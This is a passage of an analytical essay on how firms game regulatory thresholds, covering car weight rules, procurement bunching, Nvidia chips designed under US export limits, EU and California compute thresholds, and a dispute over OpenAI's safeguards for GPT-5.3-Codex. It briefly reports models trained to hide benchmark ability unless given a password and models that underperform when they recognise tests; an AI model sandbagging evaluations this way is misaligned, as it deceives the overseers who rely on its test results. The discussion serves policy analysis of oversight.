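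The government still had reason to take weight into account. A single target for all cars would have been much harder for heavy cars to meet, and in Ito and Sallee's simulation it was less efficient than the weight-based rule unless companies could trade compliance with one another. Similarly, an AI rule with lighter duties for small developers spares the firms that would find the duties hardest to meet, but gives others a reason to look small.

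### Contracts just under the limit

Public procurement is closer to AI classification because an official often estimates the number that determines which rules apply. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) examined about 35,000 Italian public works contracts from 2000 to 2005. Officials had more freedom to limit auctions to invited firms below two thresholds, €200,000 and €300,000. An engineer employed by the public body estimated each project's value, and the law forbade officials to manipulate the estimate.

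There were about 400 more contracts than expected just below €200,000, an excess of 88%, and about 253 more just below €300,000, an excess of 124%. The excess came from bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority. Municipalities and provinces, which have elected leaders, showed no significant bunching.

Coviello and colleagues conclude that officials mostly got round excessively strict rules to hire contractors they trusted, which suggests that appointed officials were not simply favouring their friends. They estimate that the manipulation led to shorter works, fewer delays and smaller cost overruns. Officials also gave more repeat contracts to the same firms, and the winners were less likely to be in financial trouble.

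*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found a similar spike in the Czech Republic, where contracts bunched under new limits after a reform let officials preselect bidders below them. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners, which is hard to justify as a way to finish projects on time. But the Italian and Czech studies measured different outcomes, so they do not prove that manipulation was good for the public in Italy and bad in the Czech Republic.

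Evidence for the whole EU is closer to the Czech result. Tas, in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, examined more than two million contracts and found that 10% to 13% of authorities had a high probability of bunching. These authorities used competitive procedures less and tended to hire local firms. An earlier version (2019) reported that their contracts below the limits cost 18% to 28% more on average.

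### Interpreting a spike

A spike near a cut-off does not prove bad intent or harm. The histogram can look the same whether an official wants to save time, trusts a particular builder or takes bribes. In AI, a spike just below a capability cut-off could mean that developers had made their models safer, trained them to fail the test, or stopped testing once they got a convenient result. To find out whether risk had fallen, a regulator would need a measure that the cut-off does not use, such as accidents or an independent test.

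A spike also doesn't show which cases moved. Of the roughly 389 car versions at 1,520 kg, about 104 would probably have weighed that much anyway, and nothing in the weight data distinguishes them from the others.

Some spikes have nothing to do with regulation. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2020) found that hourly wages in administrative records cluster at round numbers, and that misreporting cannot explain it. AI cut-offs are often round too, such as 50% of a questionnaire's points or 10²⁵ operations, so a regulator could mistake this kind of clustering for gaming. To avoid this error, the regulator can compare the distribution before and after a rule begins, or check whether the spike moves with the cut-off, as it did in Japan.

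Small numbers are a bigger obstacle to detecting gaming in AI. Canadian departments, for example, had published 22 impact assessments by August 2024. If a regulator has 400 systems on its register and expects 20 of them to be just below a cut-off, it would almost never find 40 there by chance. Few AI registers are large enough for this comparison yet, and there are far too few frontier models.

The method also needs a numerical scale, so it can't be used on categories such as "preparatory task" in the EU's list of exemptions. For these, a regulator can track how many providers claim each exemption and whether providers change their product descriptions, but not their products, after the rule takes effect.

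### Smaller steps and better-placed lines

The evidence on notches shows that people adapt to rules, but how much they adapt depends heavily on the rule's design. It supports Paz's claim that companies will always adapt to finer categories and better metrics, but not the conclusion that these cannot repair risk-based regulation.

A 2008 reform in Pakistan gave wage earners the option of a tax schedule without jumps, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks. Bunching at the old limits disappeared, and the little that sometimes appeared at the new kinks was not statistically significant.

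*Graduated duties* apply this idea to regulation. Suppose the single €250,000 jump becomes five jumps of €50,000, at scores of 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. A firm now moves only if its score is within about 2.2 units of a cut-off. With eight systems per unit, about 89 systems move instead of 40, because there are more cut-offs to avoid. But each moves a shorter distance, so the firms' total loss falls from about €3.3 million to €1.5 million.

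The disadvantage is that a system with a score of 101 now has only €50,000 worth of duties. Some duties are also hard to divide. A developer can keep logs for one year instead of five, but half an outside review is of little use. Small steps can still distort decisions if each is worth a lot. For example, the US tax on cars with high fuel consumption changes at every half mile per gallon. According to *Buenas Notches*, a manufacturer could save up to $1,700 on a car just short of a step by improving it by a tenth of a mile per gallon. On average, the steps rewarded improvements at $4,720 per mile per gallon, compared with an estimated optimum of $800.

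A regulator can also move the cut-off to allow for gaming. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*, in which a designer publishes a rule, anticipating that people will spend effort or money to change their measured features. A basic result is that a designer who knows how much effort or money those changes take can often choose a rule that still sorts people correctly afterward.

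In the notch model, suppose firms can lower a system's measured score by d points at a cost of €10,000 × d² without making it less dangerous. A regulator that wants every system with a true score of 100 or more in the higher tier sets the cut-off at 95. Firms whose systems have true scores between 95 and 100 manipulate their scores to get below the cut-off. At 100 or above, manipulation costs at least as much as the duties, so the higher tier contains the systems the regulator wants in it.

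With this *safety margin* of five units, firms with harmless systems between 95 and 100 spend money on manipulation just to stay in the tier where they already belong. This again costs them about €3.3 million in total at eight systems per unit. The margin is also pointless if lowering the score actually lowers the risk, because a firm that goes from 103 to 99 has then done what the regulator wanted.

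Differences in manipulation costs between firms are a bigger difficulty. If a large company can lower its scores at a quarter of the cost small firms face, it will lower them by up to 10 units, and its systems between 100 and 105 will fall below a cut-off at 95. A cut-off at 90 would keep those systems in the higher tier, but it would also put small firms' harmless systems between 95 and 100 there, so no single cut-off sorts both groups correctly.

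*Buenas Notches* reports a related result for taxes. To prevent companies from inventing products just to avoid a tax, a government should draw the line close to the existing low-tax product. For AI, that would mean drawing the line close to clearly harmless systems, so that anything built to fit below it is nearly harmless. The higher tier's duties would then apply to a larger number of borderline systems.

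Bommasani and colleagues recommend updating thresholds as technology changes. This keeps a rule relevant but does not stop gaming. Japanese carmakers adjusted to new weight limits, and appointed officials in Italy adapted quickly when a 2006 reform moved the procurement limits.

### More triggers and rules against splitting

*Alternative triggers* put a system in the higher tier if any one of several measures reaches its cut-off. Suppose the higher tier's duties would cost a developer €250,000, while getting below a capability cut-off would cost €160,000 and getting below a cut-off on user numbers would cost €120,000. Either change alone would cost less than the duties, but the developer needs both to avoid the higher tier. Together they would cost €280,000, so the developer accepts the duties.

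Adding a second trigger limits gaming only if developers must make a separate change to stay under each one. Training compute and model size tend to fall together, so a trigger based on size would add little to one based on compute. Each new trigger also flags more harmless systems, as happens with the maximum rule in AI labs' frameworks.

*Anti-splitting clauses* count related parts as one. Under such a clause, D's owner could not lower the count of people affected by selling a separate edition to each hospital, because the regulator would add up the patients across editions. The EU's draft guidelines similarly call for judging modules by their joint purpose. It is hard to define which parts are related. Two products from one company may share code and nothing else, while companies with no shared owner may have designed their products to work together. A broad clause makes ordinary modular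 engineering risky, but firms can arrange their products to fall just outside a narrow one.

### Discretion and its price

A regulator can also reserve the power to designate a system that is below the cut-off, as the EU AI Act allows the Commission to do for general-purpose models. If a firm that stops just under the cut-off has a 50% chance of designation, it expects to save only €125,000 in duties, so it moves below the cut-off only if it starts within about 3.5 units of it, instead of 5.

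The main objection is the loss of predictability. Firms that never tried to avoid regulation could also be designated, and a start-up may find it hard to raise money if a regulator could add €250,000 to its costs after launch. Officials may also be slower to designate a politically connected company.

Published criteria and written reasons make designation fairer, but they gradually turn discretion back into a rule. *Buenas Notches* illustrates this with the US test for whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, which has twenty factors, many of them hard or impossible to measure. As rulings clarify which combinations fall on which side of the line, bunching follows. A designation power is therefore probably most useful in a rule's early years and for conduct that nobody foresaw.

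### Audits and secret tests

*Random audits* deter firms from misreporting without an inspection of every system. If auditors check 5% of systems and always find a false classification, a firm that saves €250,000 by misreporting needs to expect a fine of more than €4.75 million to be deterred:

0.05 × (250,000 + fine) > 250,000

If they check 25%, a fine of just over €750,000 is enough. Audits require staff and disrupt honest firms. They also do nothing about avoision, because a firm that has complied with the letter of the rule will pass.

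Bunching can help auditors choose where to look, and Tas recommends such statistical tests for finding manipulative procurement authorities. In the Japanese data, about 73% of the car versions at 1,520 kg were there because of the rule, compared with about 10% of all cars, which suggests how much targeting audits could help. But if auditors looked only near the cut-off, firms would aim a little lower, so some audits should stay random.

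Yew and colleagues recommend independent assessments and technical standards. The standards would specify which benchmarks to use and how to count compute when a developer spreads training across many machines. Standard benchmarks prevent a developer from choosing the tests on which its model looks weakest, but a published test is easier to prepare for. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to hide their ability on a benchmark unless the prompt contained a password.

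An evaluator can use *undisclosed tests* to make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for specific questions. The developer then can't predict its model's tier before testing, and will struggle to challenge a result without seeing the questions. The evaluator could let an independent expert inspect them, or publish old questions after replacing them. Secret questions offer less protection if a model can recognise that it is being tested, because it can then underperform even on questions it hasn't seen.

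## AI chips and training runs near numerical thresholds

Products designed around a cut-off are easiest to find among AI chips, because the legal limits and the chips' specifications are mostly public. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China mainly to slow the development of AI with military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, has changed the limits repeatedly since 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, twice responded with new chips that were just under the limits.

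### The A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought advanced chips under control because China could use them to modernise its military. A chip needed a licence only if it met a joint condition:

controlled = (processing power ≥ 4,800) AND (link speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second)

Processing power here is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. Link speed, which is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, was a reasonable second factor because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

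| Chip | Processing power (limit 4,800) | Link speed, GB/s (limit 600) | Licence needed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the links between chips and leaving the processing power almost unchanged. The rule covered only chips that exceeded the thresholds for both factors, so lowering either one was enough, and Nvidia lowered the one that mattered less to its customers. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by organizing the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

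### Density limits and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from the test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed. The Bureau reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones.

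The new test kept the 4,800 limit on processing power, now called *total processing performance* or TPP, and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres:

licence = (TPP ≥ 4,800) OR (TPP ≥ 1,600 AND density ≥ 5.92)

The density limit makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 9,600 and an area of 800 mm², giving it a density of 12. If its maker sold it as four 200 mm² chips, each would have a TPP of only 2,400 but would still need a licence because its density would still be 12. If the maker split it into seven, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,370 and need no licence, but users would have to connect many more chips. A summary from the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

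The Bureau also created a middle tier for slightly weaker data-centre chips. These had a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could ship them to China after notifying the government, if the government did not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, were exempt from these controls below a TPP of 4,800 and needed only a notification above it.

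Nvidia's specifications, some published and some reported by the press, put its next chips for China here:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Closest limit | Duty under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Over both | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Over both | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP 2,400 | None |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density 3.2 | None |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP 1,600 | None |
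| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | TPP 4,800 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | about 4,710 | 7.7 | TPP 4,800 | None |

The H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090 D are each within 4% of a limit, though not all of the same limit. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three data-centre chips also fall outside the notification tier, even though notifying the government is much less burdensome than applying for a licence.

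The H20 makes the opposite compromise to the H800. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but its links are just as fast, at 900 GB/s, because link speed no longer counted toward the limits. Its memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new word or fragment. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H100 for training but quite good at answering users' questions, an ability that neither limit measured.

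The density threshold also gave Nvidia a reason to use more silicon than the H20 needed. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 has a density below 3.2 only if its silicon covers more than 740 mm². The H20 has the same 814 mm² of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing capacity switched off. This resembles how carmakers in Japan made cars heavier to get an easier fuel-economy target.

The RTX 4090 D was exempt partly because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres. If it had, the card would have needed a licence because its density was 7.7.

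### The 2025 and 2026 rules

In April 2025 the US government used its discretion to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay below every published limit. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the government let Nvidia resume sales three months later.

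President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would also allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, both far more powerful, in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra, a legal news site, reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse, if the chip is below two limits:

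case-by-case review = (TPP < 21,000) AND (memory bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s)

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

The H200 and MI325X figures come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl. The MI325X is within 1% of the TPP limit, closer than any of Nvidia's chips for China were to their limits. But AMD announced it in 2024, more than a year before the limit existed, and the rule mentions it by name. Being close to a limit is evidence of gaming only if the limit came first, and here officials set the limit to fit the chip.

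Under the 2026 test, a chip gets the easier treatment only if both figures are low, so a maker can't qualify by lowering just one. Under the 2022 test, one low figure was enough to avoid control.

Several conditions make it pointless to design a chip for China. The product must already have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. Exporters have to explain any change to its specifications since launch, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The total processing performance a company exports to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product, so the limit for a chip sold only in China is zero.

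### From chips to data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power abroad, as a public commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to chips in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip limits through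 remote computing. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government had said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce.

In H200s, the new limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 in roughly 57 days on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same processing power each. With 757 chips, the same work would take about 153 days. A data centre just below the limit could therefore train a model like V3, but not the much larger models that leading companies train today.

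To prevent splitting, the rule counts data centres as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Five sites with 700 H200s each would together be far over the limit if they were linked, but each would be under it if they were separate. The law firm Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the computing power for Chinese customers apart from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but a limit per data centre also encourages this kind of reorganisation.

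Nvidia has stopped using the route that opened in January. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that China had been refusing most H200 deliveries, which a Georgetown researcher attributes to China wanting to build demand for its own chips.

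### Compliance or a workaround?

Nvidia almost certainly designed chips to fit below the limits. It told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that customers couldn't program it to exceed that test. People disagree about whether designing chips this way was wrong.

On one view, Nvidia did what companies can be expected to do when a government publishes a limit. The government could have banned all AI chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2023 rule that it wanted its controls to be "as focused as possible", and it deliberately included an exemption for gaming chips. Technopolis News reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued this April that giving up the Chinese market would do the United States a disservice. Some officials now take a similar position. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export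 License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a statement by Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

Other officials thought redesigned chips defeated the purpose of the rule. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular threshold and it still enabled China to do AI, she would put it under export controls the next day.

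The H800 had nearly all of the H100's processing power, and the Bureau itself found their training ability comparable, which suggests that the joint condition achieved little while it lasted. "Avoision" is a fair word for the H800. But the H20 had 85% less processing power than the H100, so the rule did reduce what the chip could do in training. The rule was weakest on running finished models, where officials hadn't set a limit, and it's hard to blame Nvidia alone for that omission.

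### Compute thresholds in the EU and California

Training compute is a similar number but harder to check. Anyone can test a chip against its specification sheet, but a training run happens once, inside a company that may never publish the total compute.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, model size and the number of business users. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists the duties that come with this classification: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, collecting information on serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

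The count is cumulative and, under the Act's preamble, covers activities meant to improve a model's abilities before release, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of *synthetic data*, which is training material produced by another AI model. Compute that the finished model uses to answer customers doesn't count. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers accept an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, could have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is just above it.

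California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, uses a joint condition for its heaviest duties, including a published safety framework:

full duties = (training > 10²⁶ operations) AND (annual revenue > $500 million)

A developer that passes only the compute cut-off has lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Revenue is harder to game than compute. Hardly any company would turn away revenue to avoid writing a safety framework, and moving it to a sister company wouldn't help, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. A large company that wanted to avoid the full duties would have to keep its compute figure below the cut-off, and that figure also includes later fine-tuning and other material changes.

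### More ability per counted operation

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without increasing the compute that counts toward a threshold. The last column shows the largest conventionally trained model that a developer could match with 10²⁵ operations, if the estimated savings hold at that scale.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Conventional equivalent of 10²⁵ |
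|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continues to train a finished model | No general figure | – |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an older one | Up to about 10 times | Up to 10²⁶ |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and trains it further | 20% to 76% | 1.25 × 10²⁵ to 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Inference | Lets the model use 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | About 100 times | About 10²⁷ |

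*Fine-tuning* matters most as a way around compute thresholds where a law doesn't count it. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer that would exceed a threshold by training a bigger model from scratch, so it instead gives an existing model a second large round of general training. Each round is below the threshold, but the total is above it. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, may have allowed this because it didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute, and proposed counting it above 15%. The EU and California count fine-tuning, so developers mostly can't avoid their thresholds this way.

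*Model reuse* is harder to deal with. In *knowledge distillation*, for example, a new model learns to imitate an older one's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the AI Act doesn't clarify how to treat this when the older model is itself below the threshold. They want regulators to allow for the tenfold saving, in effect treating a reused model with 2 × 10²⁴ counted operations as if it had 2 × 10²⁵. But ten is an upper limit, so always multiplying by ten would cover many weak models. Estimating the saving for each model would mean measuring ability, which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

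Using more compute for *inference*, the running of a finished model, offers the largest saving in training compute but makes each answer more expensive. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos put the possible saving at 1,000 to 10,000 times, in exchange for 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer. If a developer sells a billion answers a year that cost one cent each to produce, even 100 times more compute per answer raises the yearly bill from $10 million to $1 billion. Renting enough H100s for a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs very roughly $14 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% of the chips' top speed. No developer would add that much to its yearly bill to save on training or avoid regulatory paperwork. But a user who needs only a few very good answers, possibly someone planning a cyberattack, could afford the extra compute.

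Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, defends the thresholds against worries of this kind. It argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of being caught. This is persuasive about secret training runs, but it doesn't address the four techniques, because a developer that distils a model can stay under the threshold without lying. The article's other suggestion is more useful here. A law could require tests for any model that passes any one of three cut-offs, for compute, cost or ability, as versions of a vetoed California bill did. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", but the ability cut-off would catch a model that had saved compute by any of the four techniques.

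### Do models bunch below the lines?

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and no known model above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ by April 2025. It forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81).

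These figures are counts of models above each threshold, but bunching would appear just below it. Kumar and Manning say it is unclear which standard statistical curve, if any, fits the distribution of training compute, so a researcher can't simply copy the method used for Japanese cars.

Their data do allow a rough substitute. They found that models ten times as large as others got, as a group, about 8 to 12.6 times as much of the year's total training compute. Since each of those models also uses about ten times as much, the *number* of models must be similar in both groups, between 0.8 and 1.26 times as many. In other words, developers release roughly as many models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations as between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If about 15 a year is also right for the range around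 the EU line, the expected number between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ is

15 × log₁₀(10 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.5 models a year

Chance alone would put five or more models there in about 2% of years, so a regulator might reasonably become suspicious at five.

Cutting compute slightly makes a model only slightly worse. According to an early and influential estimate of how models improve with scale, the error that training tries to reduce is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. A developer that planned 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and stopped at 10²⁵ would have an error about 1% higher, which many would accept. One that planned 5 × 10²⁵ would have an error about 8% higher, a large increase by the standards of the field. Suppose, then, that every developer planning between 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations cuts compute to just below the threshold, and nobody else does. That adds about 1.7 models a year just below the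 threshold, for an expected total of 3.2, and five or more would appear in only about one year in five. One year of perfect data would therefore probably not reveal avoidance, even if every developer with a good reason to avoid the threshold did so.

Kumar and Manning relied on a database from the research group Epoch AI that covers only notable models, such as widely cited ones, and is more likely to miss models well below the largest. They left out 2024 because models enter the database months after release. Epoch AI mostly has to estimate compute from the outside, and even an estimate it labels as confident may be wrong by a factor of about three, so a model listed at 9 × 10²⁴ operations could easily have used 2 × 10²⁵.

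The estimates are better when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or part of a word:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

| Model (2024) | Parameters in use, billions | Tokens, trillions | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
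| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72.7 | 18 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The Qwen model's training compute is 21% below the EU threshold, so counting the compute used to generate synthetic data could put it over. The three models were chosen because they are below the threshold, so they can't show that more models than expected are below it.

### Other reasons to stay small

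Each of these three models has a plausible reason for its level of training compute that is unrelated to the AI Act. Models of about 70 billion parameters are popular because customers can run them on a single server, and Meta released one in July 2023, months before EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold. The 2024 version came closer to the threshold because Meta trained it on more text. Meta also trained a model in the same family with almost four times the threshold amount of compute, which a company determined to stay below the threshold would not do. DeepSeek had a limited supply of chips, partly because of US export controls, so it had a strong reason to use compute efficiently.

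Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training. A developer that can get the ability it wants from half the compute will usually do so, with or without a threshold. Distillation is attractive for the same reason, and it also makes a model cheaper to run. Use of the four techniques is therefore poor evidence that a developer is trying to stay below a threshold, because a developer unaware of the AI Act would use all of them too.

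Developers have also shifted compute from the main training run to later training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it could get more from additional training after the main run. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before California's governor signed the law with the 10²⁶ cut-off. If OpenAI had released it a year later, the drop in compute might have looked like an attempt to stay under that cut-off.

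There is no evidence comparable to Nvidia's statement about the A800 that developers hold back training to stay under a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that developers could use the four techniques this way, but the published counts don't show that any has. Stronger evidence would be an internal plan that a company cut back after its lawyers read the law, or a training run that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations while the model was still improving quickly.

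The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops, and raising it could unintentionally provide a better test of whether developers limit their compute because of the rule. If the threshold rose to, say, 5 × 10²⁵, developers that had been staying below it to avoid the rule would have a reason to use more compute, and models should start to appear between the old threshold and the new one. Developers that stayed small to save money, or because they couldn't get chips, would have no reason to change. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, which would rise automatically as the largest runs grew. Developers would find it harder to stay just below this threshold because they can't be sure how large their competitors' next runs will be, but the same uncertainty would make it harder for honest developers to know which duties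 they will face.

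## Labs' ratings of models near their own thresholds

An AI lab that rates a model against its own capability thresholds has far more ways to influence the result than a developer trying to stay below a compute threshold, which has only one number to manage. The lab writes the thresholds and also chooses and interprets the tests. The best-documented dispute about such a rating concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Both sides accepted the rating but disagreed about which safeguards it required.

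### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares its hacking ability with that of its predecessor on three tests:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
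| Cyber Range | Carry out whole attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI requires strong results on all three evaluations before it rates a model High in cybersecurity, but doesn't treat those results as sufficient. Earlier models stayed below High because they missed at least one of the three cut-offs. In the November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI predicted that a model would soon reach High.

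GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out and would apply the safeguards as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

### One factor or a joint condition

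If OpenAI uses a model with a High cybersecurity rating internally on a large scale, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards in case the model is misaligned. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact. It conceded in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal use.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both positions. They differ by one term:

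Midas Project: safeguards required = High cybersecurity AND large-scale internal use

OpenAI: safeguards required = High cybersecurity AND long-range autonomy AND large-scale internal use

The wording favours the Midas Project. The table's requirements column lists the misalignment safeguards without mentioning autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy is in the next column, which explains the harm that the safeguards should prevent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that predates the dispute, also said that High cybersecurity would "probably" trigger these safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as the response to long-range autonomy combined with a High rating in *any* category. If the cybersecurity row required autonomy too, it would add little to that response.

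OpenAI's argument from purpose is better, because hacking skill is much less dangerous in a model that can't work alone for long.

But OpenAI's framework already allowed for this argument by listing "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement with a report showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, but OpenAI read the framework as not requiring that report.

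The difference mattered because OpenAI, as it acknowledged in the system card, had no robust evaluations or cut-off for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The evidence was mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the Cyber Range results, and US government testers watched the model make progress over tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks.

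The safeguards were required only if the model was both High in cybersecurity and autonomous, and OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each factor. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had used the first standard for both factors, the safeguards would probably have been required, since an ability that a company cannot measure well is hard to rule out. When a duty applies only if several factors are all present, a lab that requires positive evidence for each one can avoid the duty because it measures one of them poorly.

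### A company's own framework as law

The dispute had legal weight because SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

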